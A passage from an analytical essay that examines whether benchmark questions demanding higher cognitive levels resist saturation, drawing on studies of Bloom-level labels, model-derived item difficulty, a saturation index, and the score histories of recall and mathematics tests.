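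The drop in mathematics may come from the benchmarks that supplied the questions. The problems range from primary-school word problems, in GSM8K, to competition problems for gifted students. Huber and Niklaus classified GSM8K as application, and Li and colleagues adapted their labelling instructions from that study. If GPT-4o put most word problems under Apply and most competition problems under Analyze, the drop mainly shows that competition problems are harder than primary-school ones. Scores by level within each source would settle the question, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

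One of Li and colleagues' examples of failed analysis also looks more like a disagreement about facts. The question asks which fundamental force a pure gauge theory (a theory built on a certain kind of symmetry) can never describe. Qwen3-14B reasoned that gravity is the exception and chose it, while the answer key lists the weak nuclear force. Li and colleagues write that the model contradicted its own argument, but its answer follows from that argument.

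### Testing the same knowledge at different levels

A better comparison keeps the subject matter the same and changes only the level. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in medicine in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*. Their lowest level consists of multiple-choice questions from the medical benchmarks MedQA and MedMCQA. For the middle level, they rewrote each question in six ways. In some versions the model judges whether a statement is true. In others it checks a proposed answer and corrects it if necessary, or decides whether the correct answer is among the options. At the highest level, the model works through a hospital patient's record, orders examinations and makes a diagnosis.

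Guessing pays off more on a true-or-false question than on one with four options, so Zhou and colleagues corrected every score for it:

corrected score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns 73% correct into (0.73 − 0.25)/0.75, or 64%. Llama 3 70B had corrected scores of 64% and 61% on the two benchmarks at the lowest level, 42% and 36% at the middle level, and 18% at the highest.

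The first drop is informative because both levels test the same medical facts. A model can often pick the most plausible of four options without being able to say whether that option is true on its own. It is less clear that the middle level tests "application", since judging a statement true or false may need only recall. Many MedQA questions, by contrast, describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, and the surgery raters in Adelaide would have counted some of those as problem-solving. The levels in this study therefore reflect the format of the question more than the thinking required to answer it.

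The second drop is harder to interpret because the scoring also changes. A correct diagnosis earns credit equal to the share of the patient's recorded examinations that the model ordered. A model that diagnosed 60% of patients correctly and ordered half of the examinations each time would score 30%. Some of the fall to 18% may come from this rule. A model also loses points for skipping an examination that the hospital performed unnecessarily.

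*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* keeps the content and format fixed across levels. A language model wrote short scenarios in which somebody neglects a recommended practice, for example a teacher who never quizzes students on earlier material. Each scenario has four multiple-choice questions, one per level, and the correct practice is the same in all of them. At Remember, the options describe practices. At Understand, they explain what went wrong, and at Apply, they give plans for next time. At Analyze, each option lists the advantages and disadvantages of a practice.

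| GPT-4o's accuracy | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 71% | 66% | 71% |
| Understand | 61% | 60% | 73% |
| Apply | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Analyze | 88% | 61% | 84% |

GPT-4o scored highest on analysis in two of the three fields. In one of them, teaching, it scored 40 points higher on analysis than on application. The pros and cons may help, because they give a model more text to match against the scenario. If rewording can change scores this much while the content stays the same, a gap of 15 or 20 points between different benchmarks is weak evidence about cognitive level.

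### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

All these studies average scores within a level. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how hard each question is for models, then tested whether human labels predict that difficulty. They used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that compared thousands of open models on the same benchmarks. They fitted the Rasch model to results from six benchmarks, treating each language model as a student. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they had 5,611 models' answers to 1,170 questions.

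Other researchers had already labelled ARC questions with a Bloom level from Remember to Evaluate, a "depth of knowledge" on a four-step scale from recall to extended thinking, and an expert rating of easy, medium or hard. Many questions also have a school grade.

All these labels correlated positively but weakly with difficulty for models on ARC. Kordi and colleagues call correlations below 0.3 "weak", and none of the exceptions they name involves Bloom levels, so the correlation for Bloom level is between 0 and 0.3. The correlation for the Brazilian medical students was 0.17, so cognitive level seems to predict difficulty about as poorly for models as it did for those students.

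Noise in the difficulty estimates can't explain the weak correlation. When Kordi and colleagues re-estimated difficulty from a random quarter of the language models, the order of the questions hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.998). Newer models not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder. Errors in the Bloom labels probably matter more, but with the label reliability of 0.7 assumed earlier for trained raters, even a measured correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true one of only 0.36.

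The two kinds of difficulty can differ greatly on individual questions. One question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is among the hardest tenth of questions for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A question for eighth-graders about the harm that dams do to rivers is among the easiest tenth.

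Other human measures of difficulty did little better. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, college questions weren't reliably harder for models than high-school ones. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. But Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, and a correlation is harder to detect when all the questions are difficult.

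Kordi and colleagues infer that models and people find different things difficult. That may be right, but they compared models with human labels, not with students' answers. The experts in the Brazilian study often misjudged what students find hard, and similar mistakes may explain some of the mismatch here. The leaderboard's scoring of ARC may also have contributed. It checked which option's text a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model all the options together. A question can be hard under this method because the correct option is worded unusually.

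Still, the difficulty scale is related to how models learn. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups of increasing difficulty and trained seven models on one group at a time. Where training helped, it usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and on distant groups some models did worse than before training. ARC was an exception, where training barely changed performance on any group.

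People who build benchmarks can't make them hard for models just by choosing questions that demand advanced thinking from people. They have to try the questions on models. If cognitive level barely predicts which questions models get wrong, raising it also won't delay saturation much by making questions harder. This conclusion covers only school science and levels up to Evaluate, since the ARC labels don't include Create.

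### Stronger models in 2026

The models in these studies are mostly old or small. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* gives scores by level for three leading models of early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They answered 1,854 hard multiple-choice questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, at the four levels from Apply to Create.

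| Subject and model | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Machine learning: Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.4 | 84% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Corporate finance: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Corporate finance: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| Corporate finance: GPT-5.4 | 84% | 78% | 82% | 82% |
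| Personal finance: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Personal finance: Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Personal finance: GPT-5.4 | 73% | 85% | 81% | 85% |

Scores don't fall consistently towards Create. In eight of the nine rows, the score for Create is higher than the score for Apply. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, so both may have had an advantage. But GPT-5.4 did neither, and its scores don't fall towards Create either.

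The way Gemini wrote the questions probably explains much of the flatness in the scores. At every level, it worked out a chain of steps from a textbook chapter to a single answer, then wrote a question that requires those steps. Even at Create, the model being tested only has to pick an option, which is why *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* leaves out Evaluate and Create. The scores therefore measure how well models solve multi-step problems labeled with different levels more than how well they create new work.

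Before any model answered the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 checked, among other things, whether each one had exactly one correct option and matched its intended level. Create questions passed 80% of these checks, compared with 96% to 98% at the other three levels.

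## Saturation across sixty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models, and scores from a single moment don't show how soon that will happen. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to find out which features are associated with saturation. They didn't label the benchmarks by cognitive level, but they recorded each one's answer format, age, size and who wrote its items. Differences in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of cognitive level.

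### Choosing and describing the benchmarks

The researchers began with 61 technical reports and model cards that major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents mention 190 benchmarks. Of these, the researchers considered only text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents and had clear scoring rules and enough leaderboard data. A search of highly cited papers produced two more candidates, and the researchers added others where they had too few of one kind, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

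Twenty-three researchers described each benchmark on 14 properties, and a second person reviewed every entry. They also copied the scores of the five best models from a public leaderboard. The team acknowledges that relying on leaderboards is a weakness, because many lack the newest models. If developers stop submitting results to an old benchmark, its top five scores may stay close together because no better model has been tested on it.

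### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. With scores written as fractions, the calculation has four steps:

- effective items = √(number of items)
- standard error of the gap = √((best × (1 − best) + fifth × (1 − fifth)) / effective items)
- R = (best − fifth) / standard error of the gap
- index = exp(−R²)

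The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". An index of 0.7 means the gap is about 0.6 standard errors.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 items. The effective number of items is 100. The standard error is √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12)/100), which is 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. R is 0.02/0.044, or 0.45, and the index is exp(−0.45²), or about 0.82. The table adds two variations.

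| Best and fifth scores | Items | Effective items | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 88% | 10,000 | 100 | 4.4 points | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 90% and 88% | 100 | 10 | 14.0 points | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 30% and 28% | 10,000 | 100 | 6.4 points | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Taking the square root of the number of items makes the standard error much larger. The usual formula counts all 10,000 items, which would reduce the standard error in the first example to 0.44 points. The two-point gap would then be 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be luck, and the index would be practically 0. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that test size wouldn't dominate the result. This is defensible because some errors on a leaderboard, such as those caused by different prompts, don't shrink when a test gets longer. But it means the index can be high even when the models clearly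 differ.

The choice also matters for real benchmarks. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems. The published index is 0.92. Counting all 500 items would reduce it to 0.14, although chance could still easily explain the gap. The number of benchmarks above 0.7 therefore depends heavily on this convention. Comparisons between benchmarks of equal size are safer, because the convention doesn't change their order.

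In the third example, the best model fails 70% of the items, yet the index is higher than in the first. The formula includes the gap between models but not the distance to a perfect score, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. A gap of the same size also counts for less in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is largest. The third example is stagnation, not saturation, by Akhtar and colleagues' own definition. They give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

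*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives a benchmark one score for how well it separates models and another for how much headroom remains, then combines these with a measure of the benchmark's impact. The two scores would distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck.

### Which features predicted saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. This count includes tests on which scores have stagnated, such as LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks that had an index of 0.99 although its best score was about 79%.

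Answer format made no meaningful difference to saturation between the 28 closed-ended benchmarks, where a model picks an option, and the 31 open-ended ones, where it writes an answer. The two groups were of similar age, so age is unlikely to have hidden an effect. However, with groups this small, a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks could still be statistically insignificant.

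Age and test size predicted saturation most consistently when all the features were analysed together, but age alone had only a weak effect. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The combined analysis fits the data closely (R² of 0.88), but it uses many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, so it may fit new benchmarks much less well.

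Part of the effect of test size comes from the index's formula. In the first two examples above, the models have the same scores, and the index is lower on the larger test only because the formula includes the number of items. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models' true abilities are further apart on larger tests.

Hiding the test items didn't seem to help either, but the evidence is thin. The conference version of the paper compares 52 public benchmarks with only eight private ones, and Akhtar and colleagues found similar indices in both groups. With so few private benchmarks, the difference in saturation rates would have to be nearly 40 points to stand out from chance, so the comparison can't rule out a large benefit. Privacy can keep items out of training data, but it can't stop models from improving until they all answer the items correctly.

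Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Of the sixty benchmarks, 24 were expert-written, 18 were crowdsourced, 13 combined human and automatic work, and five were fully synthetic. Two of the expert-designed tests, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated despite years of use. But the groups differed significantly in age, and the crowdsourced tests were older on average, so few benchmarks can be compared at similar ages.

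This result comes closest to supporting the idea that higher-level tests take longer to saturate. Experts are probably more likely to write questions that require analysis, whereas many crowdsourced tests cover everyday situations or short passages. But experts can also write recall questions about obscure facts, so their tests might take longer to saturate because the questions are difficult, regardless of the kind of thinking they require.

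The comparison of languages shows that age can create a false pattern. Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, at 33 months old on average compared with 49. Akhtar and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that multilingual tests last longer. Tests of higher-level skills may likewise seem to last longer because they are newer. Benchmarks with documented faults were more often saturated, but they were also older (52 months, compared with 31). Faults can also make saturation less likely by keeping every model below a perfect score, as happened with the SWE-bench coding test.

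### Why answer format is a poor substitute for cognitive level

The result on format provides little evidence about cognitive level. Akhtar and colleagues classify Math-500 as free-form because the model writes out its answer, but each problem has one correct answer, so a program can check the response against a key. GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, is multiple-choice, although many of its questions need several steps of reasoning.

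The table below lists six of the benchmarks by the cognitive level their questions mainly seem to demand. The levels are rough judgements for illustration only. The best scores marked "about" for TruthfulQA, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam were calculated from the published gaps and standard errors, and the index for GPQA Diamond from its published scores.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Plausible level | Items | Best score | Index |
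|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often answer with a misconception | Remember | 817 | about 91% | 0.55 |
| Math-500 | Competition mathematics | Apply or Analyze | 500 | 99.2% | 0.92 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Analyze | 564 | 87.7% | 0.80 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | Apply or Create | 1,000 | about 92% | 0.77 |
| LiveBench | Mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks | Mixed | 1,000 | about 79% | 0.99 |
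| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | Mixed | 2,500 | about 38% | 0.22 |

Among these six benchmarks, the recall test is less saturated than the three that seem to demand higher cognitive levels, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Six benchmarks are too few to settle the question, especially since they differ in age, size and difficulty. Errors in the data also affect the index. The published table lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, but the set has only 198, and using the correct number would raise its index to 0.88.

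The index also describes the leaderboards at one moment, in or before early 2026, while the hypothesis is about how soon after release a benchmark saturates. A two-year-old test and an eight-year-old test with the same index may have saturated at very different speeds. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to label the items by cognitive level and track the top scores from release.

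Changing a test's format while keeping its content shows the effect of format more clearly than comparing different tests. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, did this with a method they call answer pooling. They combined the answer options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model can no longer succeed by ruling out the three wrong options written for one question, because the list also contains plausible answers to the other questions.

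On 380 questions from RACE, a collection of reading tests from school exams, the two best models scored 96.3% and 95.8% with ordinary multiple choice, but 92.9% and 86.3% with pooled answers. The saturation index for the top five of the eleven models fell from 0.68 to 0.13. On QuALITY, which uses longer passages, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 to 46 points.

The models lost points only when the other options were plausible. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options on QuALITY with answers to questions about other passages, every model scored at least as high as it had on ordinary multiple choice, so the longer list of options did not in itself cause the drop.

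The passages, questions and correct answers stayed the same, and a fixed key could still mark everything. Cognitive level and checkability therefore hardly changed, but the models' scores spread out considerably. This is consistent with the result from the 60 benchmarks, since the broad categories "open-ended" and "closed-ended" barely reflect how hard it is to find the right answer. The models in this experiment also varied widely in strength and answered with little or no extended reasoning, so five of the strongest reasoning models might still score close together on the pooled version.

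### Tests without a fixed answer

Most of the 60 benchmarks have answers that can be checked with a key, a program or a reference text, and none is devoted to stories, essays or research plans. The study therefore can't show whether tests without checkable answers take longer to saturate. The seven writing tests that Majumdar added, including tests of stories and poetry, provide some of this evidence. Most had stagnated, and all but one had a high saturation index.

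Majumdar's comparison also includes question-answering benchmarks, whose results fit an explanation based on unclear answers better than one based on cognitive level. On Natural Questions and QuAC, where it is often unclear which answer is wanted, the best models' scores bunched well below perfect. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions with clear answers, scores were higher and less bunched. All three benchmarks mainly require a model to recall facts or understand a text, so unclear answers could cause stagnation even at the lower cognitive levels. But Natural Questions and QuAC are also much older than SimpleQA, and their leaderboards may include few recent models.

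The formula for the standard error also suits the writing results poorly, because it is meant for answers marked right or wrong, and ratings of stories usually vary much less than such marks. If most stories get between 7 and 9 out of 10, the ratings might have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the formula would use about 40.

Suppose the best model averages 85% and the fifth 75% on 100 writing prompts. The published formula gives an index of 0.73, which counts as high saturation despite the ten-point gap. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points and the effective number of prompts stayed the same, the index would be below 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty. Until someone recalculates the index with the actual spread of ratings, it is unclear how many of these writing tests have stopped separating the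 best models.

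## Fact-recall tests and mathematics tests since 2020

Dated scores from two families of benchmarks show how long tests last, which Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot of leaderboards couldn't show. One family consists of factual questions, mostly at the Remember level. The other consists of mathematics problems, which require application and analysis. Nearly all the questions in both have one short correct answer, so they take about the same effort to mark.

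### Factual knowledge: MMLU and SimpleQA

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020. It has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from high-school geography to professional law. One is about why governments regulate monopolies. The largest version of GPT-3 got 44% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 92%, and newer models have hardly improved on that. Scores therefore levelled off after about four years, but MMLU is only partly a test of recall.

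Purer tests of recall were also becoming less useful. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older collections of factual questions, as saturated, although Natural Questions is closer to stagnation. The paper introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Models must answer without multiple-choice options or web search. GPT-4o got 38% right, and o1-preview, the best model at release, got 43%.

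The questions are hard by design. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that the builders selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and that later filtering partly selected for difficulty for three newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar Google test, FACTS Parametric. Wikipedia supports every answer, and the builders kept only questions that were challenging for models. "What is the capital of France?" is at the same cognitive level, but a test of such questions couldn't rank any current models.

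Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in September 2025. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) explains that some of the original answers were wrong. The best score on the shorter test at its release was 55.6. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 55.6 is an F1 score, which gives some credit to a model that declines to answer instead of guessing:

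F1 = 2 × (share correct × share correct when attempted) / (share correct + share correct when attempted)

Suppose a model attempts 600 of the 1,000 questions and gets 450 right. It has answered 45% of all questions correctly and 75% of those it attempted, which gives an F1 of 56%. Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions answered correctly, so a low score may reflect declined questions as well as a lack of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carried no penalty. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%.

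### Mathematics: from word problems to research

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in October 2021, contains 8,500 primary-school word problems. In one, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. The best early system, which used a second model to choose among many attempted solutions, scored 55%. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, and the best models reached about 97% in 2024.

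MATH is a few months older and much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from school competitions, and the best model they tested in March 2021 solved 7%. By September 2024, o1 solved 95% of Math-500, the subset that most developers report, and the best score has since passed 99%.

Developers then turned to the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 problems, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (timkellogg.me, 2025), a transcription of Google's figures, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the 2025 problems without tools and 100% with code execution.

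FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns an answer, often an integer or a formula, which a program can check. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with such answers usually require quite different skills from contests that ask for proofs. FrontierMath problems therefore demand a lot of analysis, but the model doesn't have to create anything that a mathematician must judge.

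Scientific American reported that the first models to attempt these questions solved less than 2% of them. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 24% around the end of 2024, and the record was 40.7% by the end of 2025. The problems are also very hard for people. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams of exceptional students and subject experts had 4.5 hours and internet access for 23 questions, and a small model, o4-mini, beat the average team.

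By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of the year. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Claude Opus 5 solved 30, so the test still separates some strong models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but Anthropic's models have done well without that access.

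The 2026 rise in FrontierMath scores looks steeper than it was because Epoch AI corrected the test partway through the year. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. The record before the corrections was 50%, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. If no model could have matched the answer key on a third of the problems, the highest possible score was about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached three-quarters of that. On that assumption, the corrections explain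 more than half of the rise from 50% to 94%.

The table puts the two histories side by side. The levels are rough judgements.

| Test | Main level | Released | Early best score | Later high score | Time to get near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Remember to Analyze | September 2020 | 44% | 92% (2024) | 4 years |
| SimpleQA, then SimpleQA Verified | Remember | October 2024 | 43% | 72% (December 2025) | Not there by December 2025 |
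| GSM8K | Apply | October 2021 | 55% | 97% (2024) | 1.5 years |
| MATH | Apply and Analyze | March 2021 | 7% | 99% | 3.5 years |
| AIME | Analyze | New problems yearly | 74% (September 2024) | 95% without tools (November 2025) | About a year |
| FrontierMath | Analyze | November 2024 | under 2% | 94% (September 2026) | Under 2 years |

### Whether recall outlasted reasoning

Fact-recall tests stayed difficult for models longer than contest mathematics tests did. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the AIME and 72% on SimpleQA Verified. The hypothesis predicts a higher score on SimpleQA Verified, since recalling a fact, such as who won an award, takes far less thought than solving an AIME problem.

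The comparison with FrontierMath is less certain. It came out within two weeks of SimpleQA, so the same generations of models were tested on both. At the end of 2025, SimpleQA was still nearer its ceiling, with a score of 72% compared with about 40% on FrontierMath. FrontierMath has since become saturated, but developers now rarely publish recall scores. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include SimpleQA, MMLU or AIME.

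On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 1.2 right answers for every wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 2.6. If this ratio grew by the same factor again, the score would be about 85%, and a second such increase would bring it to 92%. Top scores on this test may therefore also be near the maximum by now. Even then, the two tests would have taken about equally long to reach that point, which the hypothesis does not predict.

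Comparing tests from different years reveals little about cognitive level. MMLU and MATH lasted three to four years, and AIME and FrontierMath only one or two, because models have improved faster since 2024. Test builders also decide how hard the items are. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, replaces problems that have textbook-style answers with 68 open problems whose solutions a proof checker can verify, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Even that test may not last, since AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October, according to Todd.

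### Why practice helps more in mathematics

One explanation is that a model can work out the solution to a mathematics problem but must already have a rare fact in memory. OpenAI's figures from February 2025 fit this explanation well. GPT-4.5, a very large model without special training in reasoning, scored 62.5% on SimpleQA but 37% on the 2024 AIME. The much smaller o3-mini, which had such training, scored about 15% on SimpleQA and 87% on the AIME.

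In reasoning training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each answer with the key, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, 64 attempts will produce about three successes to learn from. Some of the methods that lead to a success, such as trying small cases or checking a result in a different way, also help with other problems.

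The winner of the Frank Rosenblatt Award is as easy to check as a mathematics answer, but rewarding the model for correct answers helps less with this kind of question. The model gets no reward if it never produces the right name, and if it does produce it, it mostly learns that one name, which doesn't help it name the winner of another prize. Rapid progress therefore seems to require both that answers be checkable and that practice on some items teach the model how to solve others. The rival explanation is incomplete without the second condition.

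Models can also get rare facts wrong even when they have stored them. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given a context that resembled the original article but didn't contain the answer. They counted it as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. For example, a model that knows A is the capital of B should be able to name both the capital of B and the country whose capital is A.

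Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When they could think before answering, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Size mattered more for storage. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, larger ones had stored far more of the facts. This may also explain why o3-mini, a small model, did so badly on SimpleQA.

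Thinking recovered roughly 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning training can therefore improve recall too, though less than it improves mathematics. Some SimpleQA facts may be more obscure than those in Wikipedia articles, so a failure to store facts could still matter more on SimpleQA.

Calderon and Yona also found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce an answer, but not when they chose from a list. This may be one reason models did so much better on MMLU than on SimpleQA. Bloom's taxonomy classes both recognising a fact and producing it as Remember, but producing it is much harder for a model.

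### What search does to a recall test

Recall tests lose most of their difficulty once a model can look things up. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without it. The medical students at Imperial College gained less from open books, but they already knew most of the answers.

When a model can search, a fact-recall test measures how well it finds and reads a page rather than what it remembers. Google therefore has a separate set of questions for search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the questions it had to answer from memory and 83.8% on the search questions. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and about 77%. Because the questions differ, the difference between a model's two scores doesn't show how much search helped, but the two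 models' scores were much closer on the search questions.

Search should help less with FrontierMath because most of its problems are unpublished, so a search engine can't return their answers. The MIT teams had internet access and still found the problems hard.

### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made of tasks that most people can do without special knowledge. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form groups of four closely related tasks, so the researchers could check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

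On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, their scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, the stricter standard separates models that score almost the same on a single try, much as answer pooling did for reading questions.

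Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Bloom's taxonomy has no level for visual perception because it classifies what students do with material they can already see and read. Counting mugs takes a person almost no thought, but a question at such a low cognitive level can still be hard for a model.

The test doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. But the weakness in vision also appears elsewhere. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test in which staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA kit and asked models in which step of the manual each piece first appears. The best models scored around 40%,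 while people seemed to manage it in well under half an hour. Checking these answers is trivial, so neither cognitive level nor the effort of marking explains why the task is hard.

### Wrong answer keys

An answer key records what one expert or a small group thinks is correct. Other experts who audit the key are in effect marking the same questions again, so wrong keys are a form of disagreement between graders on questions where they should all agree.

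Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-examined thousands of MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contain errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. A perfect model that never matched a faulty answer key would score about 93.5% on MMLU, so the best models' 92% is probably close to the real ceiling.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in several benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% of GSM8K's questions. The GSM8K figure may include loosely worded questions whose intended answers are still obvious. GPT-4 matched 92% of the answers in GSM8K's key in 2023, so 42% of them can't be wrong.

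Humanity's Last Exam has prompted more serious disputes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes it as 2,500 closed-ended questions at the limit of expert knowledge. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. Experts can disagree even about a one-word answer to a trivia question. For example, one question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, each of which lasted a fraction of a second, and it may not be a gas.

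The exam's organisers did their own review and estimated expert disagreement at about 15% for the public questions, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 answers were incorrect or physically impossible. That sample excluded pure-recall questions, so it can't be used to tell whether answer keys are wrong more often for multi-step questions than for factual ones.

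The way test builders choose questions probably explains part of the problem. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, only 190 of those are accepted. If no model happens to give the wrong answer in a key, all 50 questions with wrong keys are accepted too, and their share rises from 5% to 21%. This can happen at any cognitive level, and it gets worse as models improve.

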